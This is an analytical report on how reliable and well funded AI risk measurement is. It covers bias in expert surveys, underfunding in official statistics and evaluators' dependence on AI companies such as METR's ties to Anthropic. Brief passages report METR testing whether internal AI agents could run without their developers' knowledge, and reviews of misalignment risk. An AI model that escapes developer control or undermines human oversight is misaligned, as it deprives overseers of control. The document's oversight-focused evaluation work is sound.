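In the eighth wave, members forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defined roughly as a system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050. That date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%. Interpolating between the published figures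 puts the date when the overall chance reaches 50% closer to 2057.

### How a small difference in who answers distorts the result

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, but they weren't a random sample of researchers, because each person decided whether to answer. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about two percentage points for a result of 50% on a yes-or-no question, therefore doesn't apply.

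Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows exactly how much this matters. For any average or percentage, the gap between the respondents and the whole group is:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the group who answer, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion across the group, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and holding the opinion. If people with a certain view are as likely to reply as everyone else, ρ and the error are both zero. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the organisers obtained the sample.

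Meng also converts the error into an *effective sample size*, the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. It is at most:

f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

Meng uses a ρ of 0.05 to show how much damage a small correlation can do. With that value and a 15% response rate, the effective sample would be (0.15 / 0.85) × 400, or about 71. The 2,778 answers would be no more informative than 71 from randomly chosen researchers.

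The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, because nobody has measured it for AI researchers. It can't be calculated from the answers alone, since they include nobody who declined. A small difference in reply rates is enough to produce it. If half of all researchers hold a view, a correlation of 0.05 means that 16.8% of those who hold it reply, compared with 13.2% of those who don't. The table shows how the result depends on the assumed correlation.

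| Assumed correlation | Response rate among those who hold the view | Response rate among the others | Error | Effective sample, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 14.6% | 1.2 points | 1,765 |
| 0.05 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 6 points | 71 |
| 0.10 | 18.6% | 11.4% | 12 points | 18 |

The identity applies to averages, so it doesn't apply directly to the survey's best-known result, the 5% median. But the median is at least 5% as long as half of researchers give 5% or more, and 58% of respondents did. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, with a correlation of 0.05, the true share would be about 52% and the median would still be at least 5%. With a correlation of 0.10, the share would be about 46% and the median would fall below 5%.

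Elections are one of the few cases where researchers can find the true correlation, because the votes are counted. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 Americans from 2024. Before weighting, its estimates of Donald Trump's vote share in each state were typically off by about 12 points among confirmed voters, even though the correlation was only −0.003. Such a small correlation could cause such a large error because the respondents were a tiny fraction of the electorate, which makes the middle term of Meng's formula very large (these figures imply about 80). In Texas, the estimate from 4,222 respondents was about as accurate as one from a random sample of 19.

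That middle term is only 2.4 at a 15% response rate, so it would be wrong to use the election correlation for an AI survey. For an AI survey to miss by the same 12 points as the unweighted election data, the correlation would have to be about 0.10. Assuming a correlation of 0.05 therefore implies a miss half as large, which seems possible but is far from proven. Researchers' views on AI may affect their willingness to answer much less than voters' politics do.

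A larger survey can also be worse if its response rate is lower. AI Impacts compares its 2023 survey with a later one that was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%. With the same assumed correlation of 0.05, the larger survey would have an effective sample of about 17.

### Finding out about the people who didn't answer

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were under-represented, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to reply than average. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents to a 2019 survey were also less cited and more likely to be academics.

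These comparisons are somewhat reassuring, because most of the characteristics had little connection with people's forecasts. But they can't show whether worried academics were more likely to reply than others of the same age and seniority. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of very advanced AI also gave a median extinction risk of 5%, and such people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern. This makes a large bias from worried respondents less likely, but it doesn't rule out people skipping the survey because they find the subject silly.

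The direct test for non-response bias is to choose non-respondents at random and persuade them to answer. AI Impacts suggests a similar test, paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the results change. Paying $500 each for 400 answers would cost $200,000, twice what AI Impacts spent on respondents in 2023, and staff would also need time to chase people.

With a correlation of 0.05, a view held by 56% of respondents would be held by about 49% of non-respondents. A follow-up with 400 answers has a margin of error of about five points, so it would usually detect that seven-point gap. The organisers could then estimate the correlation and use it to correct later surveys. When Chooi did this with the election data, a correction based on the 2016 correlation cut the typical error for 2024 from 13 points to 5. The follow-up would still miss anyone who turned down $500.

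A nearly free alternative is to compare people who replied at once with those who replied only after several reminders, assuming that reluctant respondents resemble non-respondents. In 2022, reminders roughly doubled AI Impacts' response rate, from 8–9% to about 17%, so there should be plenty of late replies. This is weaker evidence, though, because people who eventually reply may still differ from those who never do.

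### How the wording changes the answer

*Big data, big problems* (2021) points out that Meng's identity doesn't directly apply when the recorded answers don't reflect what people think. The way organisers phrase a question can introduce large errors of this kind.

Grace and colleagues measured how framing affects forecasts by giving random groups different versions of the same question. One group estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other group estimated the probability that machines could do so within 10, 20 or 40 years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

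Another pair of questions produced an even bigger gap. Respondents expected machines to be able to do all *tasks* by 2047 but all *occupations* only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Wording may not explain the full 69 years. The people asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, and only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Still, an aggregator's choice to quote only one of these dates affects the reported forecast far more than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

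Answers about extinction varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% across the versions of the question. However, in a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite, members of the public estimated existential risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this would happen with AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but hasn't tested it on them.

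Organisers can also misdescribe the answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Members had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match for events. A prediction of 23% could mean a 23% chance that everyone chooses it, or near-certainty that about 23% of a divided panel will. After criticism, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

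More money would do little to solve these problems. Testing several versions of a question is cheap, and AI Impacts already does it. The tests show that the answers depend on the wording, but not which version comes closest to what people believe, or whether they had a settled belief at all.

### Employers and funders

AI company employees who own shares have a financial interest in the answers, but it isn't obvious which way this would bias them. Forecasts of rapid progress make a company look valuable, while forecasts of disaster invite regulation. In the 2023 survey, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both industry and academia. For an extremely good outcome, it was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia.

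These differences are small, so the shortage of industry respondents probably didn't change the headline result much. But "industry" covers everyone from staff at leading AI developers to people at firms that only use AI, so the comparison could hide a larger effect among the few people with the most at stake. Publishing separate results for the leading developers would help, if enough of their staff replied to keep individuals anonymous.

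The surveys have little *financial dependence* on AI companies, as far as their published funding shows, but they do depend on funders who worry about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, for example, lists its LEAP grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Grace argues that AI Impacts has little reason to please its funders, because money is easy to find and much of it goes towards reducing bias. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that someone is skewing the answers, especially as AI Impacts publishes its questions and anonymised data. It is less convincing on the choice of topics, because funders with other concerns might have paid for more questions about jobs or surveillance and fewer about extinction.

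### What a standing panel can fix

A panel's organisers can remove some of these errors from estimates of *change* by asking the same people the same questions each time. If the panel's members are more worried than other experts, and this raises the result by six points in both years, the difference between the years is still right. The same is true if a question's wording adds ten years to everyone's forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that repeated answers from individuals may help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

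In its eighth wave, LEAP again asked its members to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If LEAP had surveyed a new sample each time, a shift as small as the experts' could easily have come from a different mix of people.

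Repeating a question is useful even when the respondents change. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six, and the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. Researchers from the original two venues gave much the same answers as the full 2023 sample, so the added venues don't explain the shift. Wording doesn't explain it either. In 2023, the version of the question that produced the later date gave a wait of 34 years, which was still shorter than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022.

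A panel does much less to make the *level* of a forecast accurate. If its members were unrepresentative when they joined, asking them every month won't fix that, and the AGI date of 2050 could be off by the same amount in every wave. If the members who expect AI to matter least lose interest and drop out, the average expected impact will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. The institute avoided this problem by comparing only people who had answered both times, but that group shrinks with each wave, and those who stay for three years may be unusually interested in AI.

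## Underfunding: how a shortage of money shows in the figures

With more money, the organisers of an expert survey could track down people who didn't answer, but they still wouldn't know which wording of a question to trust. Incident records, evaluations and compute estimates also have some faults that money could fix and some that it couldn't. There is little direct evidence on what happens to AI data when money runs short. National statistics agencies have much longer records, and since 2023 three of the best-known official data sources have had visible gaps in their published figures.

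### What counts as underfunding

Underfunding means having too little money to meet a stated standard, but producers of AI data rarely state a standard, let alone what it would cost to meet it. Epoch AI came close when it said larger donations would pay for satellite tracking in China.

Other problems can look like underfunding from outside. One test is whether more money alone would bring the measurement up to its standard. AI Impacts paid its 2023 respondents only about $100,000, but its survey was not underfunded, because that was enough to run it as planned. An inefficient producer could meet the standard with the money it already has. For example, *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics* (Johnson 2026) notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now takes petrol prices from the internet for its inflation figures. An agency that could do the same but kept sending people to petrol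 stations would be wasting money.

A producer with enough money can still lack permission to hire, and one with enough staff can still lack access to information. A grant to the AI Incident Database would not reveal a failure that only a developer's engineers have seen. Lack of money and lack of access overlap a little, because money can sometimes buy a substitute for access. For example, Epoch AI's satellite images partly make up for what data centre owners don't disclose.

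### Why open data might attract too little money

Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep people from using it. Street lighting is the usual example, and an open dataset is similar. Anyone can reuse the data without paying, so the producer receives less than the data are worth to users. In theory, producers will therefore collect less data than users would jointly be willing to pay for.

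The main AI datasets are mostly open for anyone to reuse, though producers can reserve some access. The AI Incident Database is free to download, but it has offered its sponsors early and guaranteed access. A producer that relied heavily on such offers would have more income, but its dataset would be less open.

Users don't need to pay, but some pay for related work. Epoch AI charges clients for consulting and uses most of any profit to subsidise its public research. This partly solves the public-good problem, but it takes up some staff time and works best for organisations whose staff have skills that companies want to hire. It would probably work less well for an incident database, which has had to appeal for money despite its hundreds of thousands of users.

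Producers almost certainly receive less than their data are worth, but that doesn't make them underfunded. Suppose a dataset is worth $20 million a year to its users and costs $1 million a year to produce to a good standard. A producer with a grant of $1 million a year has all the money it needs, even though it receives a twentieth of what the data are worth. With $600,000 a year, it would be underfunded. The same distinction applies to official statistics. Johnson puts the part of the US economy that depends heavily on government data at about $750 billion, while the statistical agencies receive about 0.1% of government spending. Comparing these figures doesn't show whether the agencies have enough money to do their work well.

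Large philanthropic grants may solve only part of the problem. Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant to Epoch AI in October 2026 shows that open data is not always short of money. The grant is easier to reconcile with a weaker claim, that open data tends to be underfunded unless a single user values it enough to pay the whole bill. Coefficient Giving is such a user, since it relies on Epoch AI's numbers in its own analysis. Data that is slightly useful to a very large number of people may never find such a funder, and a dataset that does is at risk if the funder leaves.

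### Budgets across the four kinds of measurement

The known payments for AI measurement range from $100,000 to more than $1 billion. They cover different periods and amounts of work, so the table shows only their rough size. The last row gives the budget of a large official statistics agency for comparison.

| Kind of measurement | Payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to maintain the AI Incident Database | $100,000 |
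| Expert surveys | Open Philanthropy's grant for the LEAP panel | $1.07 million over two years |
| Compute tracking | Coefficient Giving's grant for Epoch AI's data centre tracker | $2.74 million |
| Compute tracking and other research | Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI | $22.7 million |
| Third-party evaluation | Open Philanthropy's grants for evaluations and benchmarks | About $19 million in 2024 |
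| Third-party evaluation | Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment in embedded evaluation | At least $1 billion each over five years |
| Official statistics | Budget of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics | $704 million in the 2025 financial year |

The grant for the data centre tracker alone is 27 times the grant for the incident database. Some of this gap reflects differences in cost, because evaluators need expensive computing and highly paid engineers, while the editors of an incident database mostly need time. Some of it probably arises because foundations plan their spending using forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, and estimates of compute and capability feed directly into those forecasts. A count of wrongful arrests and deepfakes is less useful for that purpose.

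So it would be wrong to call AI risk measurement as a whole underfunded. Incident records seem the most likely of the four kinds to be underfunded, but even for these, nobody has published a coverage target along with the cost of reaching it.

### Competing with AI companies for computing and staff

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) put the company's median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a whole research organisation, $600,000 for its compute budget. At list prices, that grant would buy as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher uses in a year.

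The comparison doesn't prove that Epoch AI is short of computing power. Epoch AI does different work from OpenAI and could spend some of its general funding on compute. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to run its own models, so its real costs are lower. The annual figure also assumes that daily use stays constant, which is unlikely when it is changing so quickly. A median doesn't show how much the heaviest users spend. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day for top researchers, a rate at which the $600,000 would last 26 working days. The calculation is more useful as a warning about prices, because a budget that looks generous now could soon be inadequate if good evaluation comes to require running AI agents on the scale that developers do.

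Staff are the other large expense. METR says its main constraint on publishing more and better work is hiring excellent researchers and engineers. To assess a developer's safety arguments, it needs people who understand how leading companies train their models, and those companies want to hire the same people. METR adds that fundraising partly limits its recruiting, in part because pay at those companies is rising fast. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts annual pay between about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and over $30 million for the most sought-after people.

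METR was asking for donations when it wrote this, so it had a reason to blame a lack of money for everything. Its account is more believable because it claimed only a partial effect. More money for METR alone would probably let it hire more people, but funding every evaluator at once would achieve less, at least in the short run, because they would be bidding for the same few candidates.

### Fewer prices in the US inflation figures

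BLS calculates the consumer price index (CPI), the main measure of US inflation. Its staff collect roughly 100,000 prices for goods and services and about 8,000 rents each month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). BLS stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, in April 2025, and in Buffalo, New York, in June. It also suspended collection for an average of about 15% of the sample in the other 72 areas.

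When a price is missing, BLS *imputes* it, or estimates it from other prices. It prefers prices for similar items in the same area. If there are none, it uses a broader pool, such as the same kind of item in other cities, a method called *different-cell imputation*. This weaker method produced 9% of imputed prices in February 2025, 32% in July and 36% in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025).

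The Deep Dive's *US Government Cuts Force A Third of CPI Data* misread that percentage as a share of all the data in the index, when it is a share of only the imputed prices. If BLS had to impute 10% of prices, for example, 36% of those would be 3.6% of the total, and the article would have overstated the problem about tenfold.

The effect on the headline figure seems to have been small. In *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) recalculated past inflation without the three cities. The 12-month rate matched the official one in 52 of 77 months. It was 0.1 percentage points higher in 14 months and 0.1 lower in 11, so the errors nearly cancelled out on average. But the test left out the 15% reduction in the other areas, which affected far more of the country. BLS also didn't measure the effect on figures for individual cities or products,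 although it warned that these could become more volatile.

These cuts are weaker evidence of underfunding than they first appear. BLS wrote in its *Notice of CPI collection reductions* (2025) that it cuts back when "current resources can no longer support the collection effort". But the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the BLS budget rose from $698 million to $704 million that year, a loss of only 1.6% after inflation. The more immediate problem was a staff shortage during a government-wide hiring freeze, as New England Public Media (2025) reported. Money mattered more over the long run. Groshen (2026), a former head of BLS, says that its funding has fallen 20% since 2009 after inflation and that this has slowed modernisation.

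A complete loss of funding did more damage. The US government shut down from 1 October to 13 November 2025 because Congress hadn't approved its spending, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) couldn't collect most October prices. BLS explained that it decided not to collect them afterwards partly because it lacked the resources to gather two months of data in two weeks. For rents, it carried the last known figures forward, which in effect assumed that October rents hadn't changed.

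That assumption affected the figures for months. BLS surveys each group of rented homes every six months and converts the change into a monthly rate by taking the sixth root. If rents rise by 1.8% in six months, the monthly rate is about 0.3%. Assuming no change in October leaves that 0.3% out of the index until BLS returns to the same homes in April. Graham reported in *April Housing Inflation Data Fills in The Dots That Went Missing* that a later BLS paper tested other ways to fill the gap, and all of them gave higher rent inflation than the published figures. People who read the figures that winter therefore probably thought housing costs were rising more slowly than they were.

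The gap reappeared a year later, because a 12-month inflation rate compares a month with the same month of the previous year. BLS couldn't publish a rate for October 2026 for the overall index or for most of its parts. The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (2026) explained the missing number.

BLS has recovered only slightly. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) found that it had 1,846 employees in July 2026, about 20% fewer than in 2024. Its budget for the 2026 financial year was 2% lower after inflation. It had started hiring again, but too recently for the new staff to show in the numbers.

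### The UK survey that people stopped answering

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) calculates the unemployment rate from its Labour Force Survey. Civil Service World's *ONS efforts to transform Labour Force Survey hit staff wellbeing* reports that the survey's response rate fell from 79% in 1993 to 36% before the Covid pandemic, and to a low of 17.4% in 2023. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of experimental labour market statistics* (2023) gives a rate of 14.6% for April to June 2023, down from 21.0% a year earlier. The 17.4% figure is higher partly because it includes people whose answers ONS imputed.

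If ONS approached the same number of households, the fall in the response rate from 36% to 17.4% would make the national margin of error about 44% larger. Figures for small groups lost much more precision. Uhlig reported in *Labour force survey 'collapsed to only five individuals' ONS internal emails reveal* that Richard Heys, an ONS deputy director, told colleagues in October 2023 that the sample for one industry had "collapsed to only five individuals". With a sample of five, one person can change a percentage by 20 points.

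ONS suspended the survey's estimates that month. To fill the gap, it extended the April to June figures using other records, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which reviewed the method. It used payroll tax data to estimate the growth in employment, and claims for unemployment benefits to estimate the growth in unemployment. These records cover large numbers of people, but they don't measure quite the same things as the survey. Payroll data leaves out the self-employed, for example, and some unemployed people don't claim benefits.

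The Labour Force Survey returned in February 2024 with more recent population data (McKeown, 2024, *How ONS is improving the Labour Force Survey*). Central banks were among the users most affected, because they watch the job market when they set interest rates. Diamond (2024), then the UK's National Statistician, acknowledged their difficulties in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

Public unwillingness to answer explains more of this failure than money does. The UK Statistics Authority describes a steady fall in response since about 2000, which the pandemic accelerated. Participation is voluntary, and the interviews can be long. Money and staffing seem to have affected the recovery more than the decline. Diamond wrote that ONS faced "difficult prioritisation decisions" during high inflation, and that it brought back face-to-face interviews one survey at a time, retraining interviewers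 as it went. The response rate recovered to 24.6% in 2024. Personnel Today reported that ONS also planned to spend £8 million on temporary interviewers, and that Diamond suggested compulsory participation, which Australia uses, might help. In December 2024, ONS hoped to switch to a new, mostly online survey in 2026, but warned that this could take until 2027.

A falling response rate can leave an agency underfunded even if its budget stays constant, because it raises the cost of meeting the same standard. To get 1,000 answers, an agency has to approach 1,250 households at a response rate of 80% and 5,000 at 20%. The US agency that surveys farmers now faces this problem. Pierson and colleagues report that response to its March planting survey fell from 44% to 38% in a year, and that the agency planned to enlarge its June sample by about 35%. It had also lost almost 40% of its staff.

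A larger sample doesn't remove non-response bias, but a low response rate doesn't always cause much of it. Johnson describes a study that linked a US household survey to tax records. Before the pandemic, non-response didn't bias the survey's income estimates. Since 2020 it has made them too high, and the Census Bureau now publishes adjusted weights to correct this. The researchers could find the error only because tax records existed for people who hadn't answered, and nobody has an equivalent record of what AI researchers think.

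### The health surveys that lost their main funder

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) show the effect of funding more clearly. Since the 1980s, interviewers have surveyed nationally representative samples in more than 90 low- and middle-income countries, about once every five years. The surveys cover births, child deaths, malaria, education and other subjects that many of these countries don't record well. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* describes them as an independent check on official records that made global estimates more reliable.

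The US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for most of the Demographic and Health Surveys programme. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract, due to run from 2024 to 2029, with ICF, the company that runs the surveys. *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that this stopped more than two dozen surveys already in progress. *USAID funding cuts have disrupted crucial Demographic and Health Surveys* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports that 23 countries were affected.

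People's willingness to answer did not suddenly change. Countries that had never relied on USAID's money continued their surveys without interruption, according to *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* by PRB, a US population research organisation. This comparison is about as close to an experiment as these precedents get. Countries that pay for their own surveys may also be richer or better organised, but it is hard to think of an explanation other than the loss of funding for so many surveys stopping at once.

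The damage will be hard to see in global health statistics. If a country has no new survey, researchers can still estimate its child mortality by extending the old trend or borrowing data from similar countries, so a chart can show a figure for every year. Suppose a country had a survey in 2020, missed the one due in 2025 and held the next in 2030. If child deaths began to rise in 2026, the published estimates that health ministries and donors work from might keep falling for another four years.

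Roughly as the public-good argument predicts, the shared part of the programme has been harder to replace than some of the individual surveys. About 20% of USAID's money went to core work, including free data and tools, according to PRB (2025). If that share also applied to the cancelled contract, the core work would have cost about $9.5 million a year. Host governments, the World Bank, UNICEF and others have paid for some of the surveys, since each has an interest in particular countries. The shared standards, quality checks and data access now depend on the Gates Foundation and a few other donors.

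The Gates Foundation gave the DHS Program a three-year emergency grant in July 2025. In 2026, 15 surveys were under way and researchers had received six new datasets in six months, but the programme was still smaller than before the cuts. PRB quotes a speaker as saying, "Funding is slowing. Gaps remain." ICF began looking for partners in May.

### Warning signs for AI data

The three precedents suggest four signs that a measurement is in trouble, and all four also occur in AI data. None of them is enough to show that a shortage of money is the cause.

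| Sign | Example from official statistics | Example from AI data | Possible cause other than money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More imputation | BLS used its weaker method for 36% of imputed prices, up from 9% | Epoch AI listed eight models above 10²⁵ FLOP without a numerical estimate | Developers withhold the details of training |
| Later or less frequent release | BLS is moving its state figures on job openings from monthly to annual publication | AI Impacts still hadn't published its 2024 survey in May 2026 | The team lacks time, not funds |
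| Smaller samples | One UK industry had five people in the sample | Fewer LEAP members can be compared across every wave | Members lose interest |
| Broken series | The US has no 12-month inflation rate for October 2026 | The OECD monitor changed how it classifies news stories in November 2024 | The new method is better |

In the US and UK cases, the details became unreliable before the headline figure did. BLS could lose data from three cities with little effect on the national inflation figure, and ONS had almost no data on one industry while still publishing a national unemployment rate. Similarly, the total in an AI incident count might look normal long after the editors had stopped searching the news in some languages or labelling types of harm. Aggregators mostly quote totals, so they would be among the last to notice. They could look for problems earlier by checking for sudden changes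 in the number of entries from each region or for each type of harm.

Delays are especially misleading in a count that editors update by hand, because they can look like a fall in incidents. If incidents happen at a constant rate and editors take three months to add each one, a count made on 31 December would include the events from January to September, or 75% of the year's total. If the editors lost staff and the delay grew to six months, the same count would include only 50%. The published number would fall by a third even though the number of incidents hadn't changed. An incident database could guard against this by publishing the typical delay next to each year's total.

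## Dependence on AI companies beyond direct payment

An evaluator can be well funded without money from AI companies and still depend on them for access. METR, which refuses company money, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to the August 2026 entry in its *Updates*. But much of its work concerns unreleased models and how companies use them internally, and it needs the companies' permission to see either.

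### Six ties other than fees

| Tie | Example | How it could affect a result |
|---|---|---|
| Free models and credits | A developer lets an evaluator use its models without charge | The evaluator can run fewer tests if the developer stops |
| Permission to see internal systems | Evaluators read a company's private documents | The company chooses what to show and whether to invite them back |
| Rights over publication | The company can remove passages or block a report | Readers get less evidence than the evaluator had |
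| Donations from company staff | An engineer with shares gives to a nonprofit that tests the company's models | A damaging result could cost the nonprofit its donors |
| Shared personnel | A tester used to work for the company, or hopes to | Loyalty or the hope of a job could soften the judgment |
| A funder's links to the company | A foundation's main donor owns shares in the company | The evaluator may avoid findings that would hurt its funder |

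Free use of models is the form of dependence closest to direct payment. METR receives free tokens from several developers and says it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that an evaluator that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions isn't independent, because tokens are the main product these companies sell.

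Gyges is right that the tokens are valuable, but they give a company less power over METR than cash would, because METR can't pay salaries with them. METR could also replace many of them with tokens it bought. If each of its roughly 35 employees used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, the tokens would cost about $21 million a year at list prices, a large sum that donors might cover.

### METR's terms with four AI companies

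In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used AI. The terms appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*:

- A company could withdraw for any reason before it had approved the use of its private information, and METR would not tell readers that it had taken part.
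- A company could redact or anonymise private information about itself. METR noted this in the report only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
- No company had the right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR describes the lack of an approval right as an improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit some reports for review and approval. A company's right to leave silently is more worrying, because it could make the results look better than they should. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst problems had left, readers would see a report on four companies and could not know about the fifth. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms would have hidden it if it had.

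METR also writes that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

A careful editor with no ties to AI companies might cut the same claims. The cuts would bias the report only if METR kept flattering claims that were equally weak and minor, and an outsider would need the drafts to check that. METR's account is still direct evidence that reliance on companies can change what an evaluator publishes, which is the second premise of the argument from dependence, and METR had little reason to exaggerate the effect. METR stands by its conclusions and says the effect did not extend to its main findings.

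Access also limits what METR's staff can say in public. Under the confidentiality rules METR described in February 2026, staff may comment on AI developers using only public information. Except in official communications, they should also avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to being able to do a certain task. These rules are sensible, since a leak could end METR's access, but they prevent some of the outsiders who know most about a company from using that knowledge in public debate.

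### A harsh review that Anthropic could have blocked

METR had less protection when it reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

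METR had published criticism of Anthropic before. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed.

These reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise a company that controls its access, and that Anthropic will sometimes allow the criticism to be published. They are much weaker evidence about how often companies block criticism, because readers never see a blocked review. Suppose an evaluator wrote ten reviews, five of them harsh, and the company vetoed three of the harsh ones. Two of the seven published reviews (29%) would be harsh, compared with half of those written. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has vetoed a METR review. An agreement that let evaluators disclose any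 veto would show readers how often vetoes happen.

Anthropic deepened METR's access in October by giving six METR employees company equipment and workspace, but kept the authority to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the assessment it published the next month, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

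METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, including one that was awkward for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

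| METR publication | What the companies could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, May 2026 | Withdraw silently; redact or anonymise their private information | Which redactions it considered highly relevant |
| Review on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto the review; redact any part of it | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any private information | That Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence |

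Redactions stop other people from checking a conclusion, though they don't necessarily bias it. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with deep access are meant to fill the gap by sharing their reasoned conclusions.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety. Readers can trust an accountant's opinion partly because they know which procedures the accountant followed. METR's readers have no such procedures to rely on,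 so they lose more when evidence is missing.

### Donations from company staff

In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it would take donations from AI companies' employees as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It gave this as an example of its own conflicting incentives. Its donation page, *Why donate?*, now rules out all such gifts.

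Transluce, one of the evaluators in OpenAI's pilot, still accepts such gifts and publishes their share of its revenue. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donors placed no restrictions on how Transluce used the money, and no AI developer gave Transluce money directly. The combined 38% would have been within METR's old limit, but METR would now have to refuse all of these gifts.

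Transluce's policy is to turn down money that would give a funder editorial control. Nobody who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, may evaluate that developer's systems. With each evaluation of a particular system, Transluce must also disclose whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees.

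These rules address individual conflicts of interest better than Transluce's own need for income. If Anthropic's employees stopped giving, Transluce would have to replace almost a third of its revenue. Anthropic can't simply order its staff to stop, so it has less control over this money than over a fee. But a damaging evaluation of Anthropic could make many of Transluce's donors poorer at the same time.

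The published percentages also leave out some people with a stake in the results. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they donated. An engineer who left Anthropic a month before donating and still owned millions of dollars of its shares wouldn't count.

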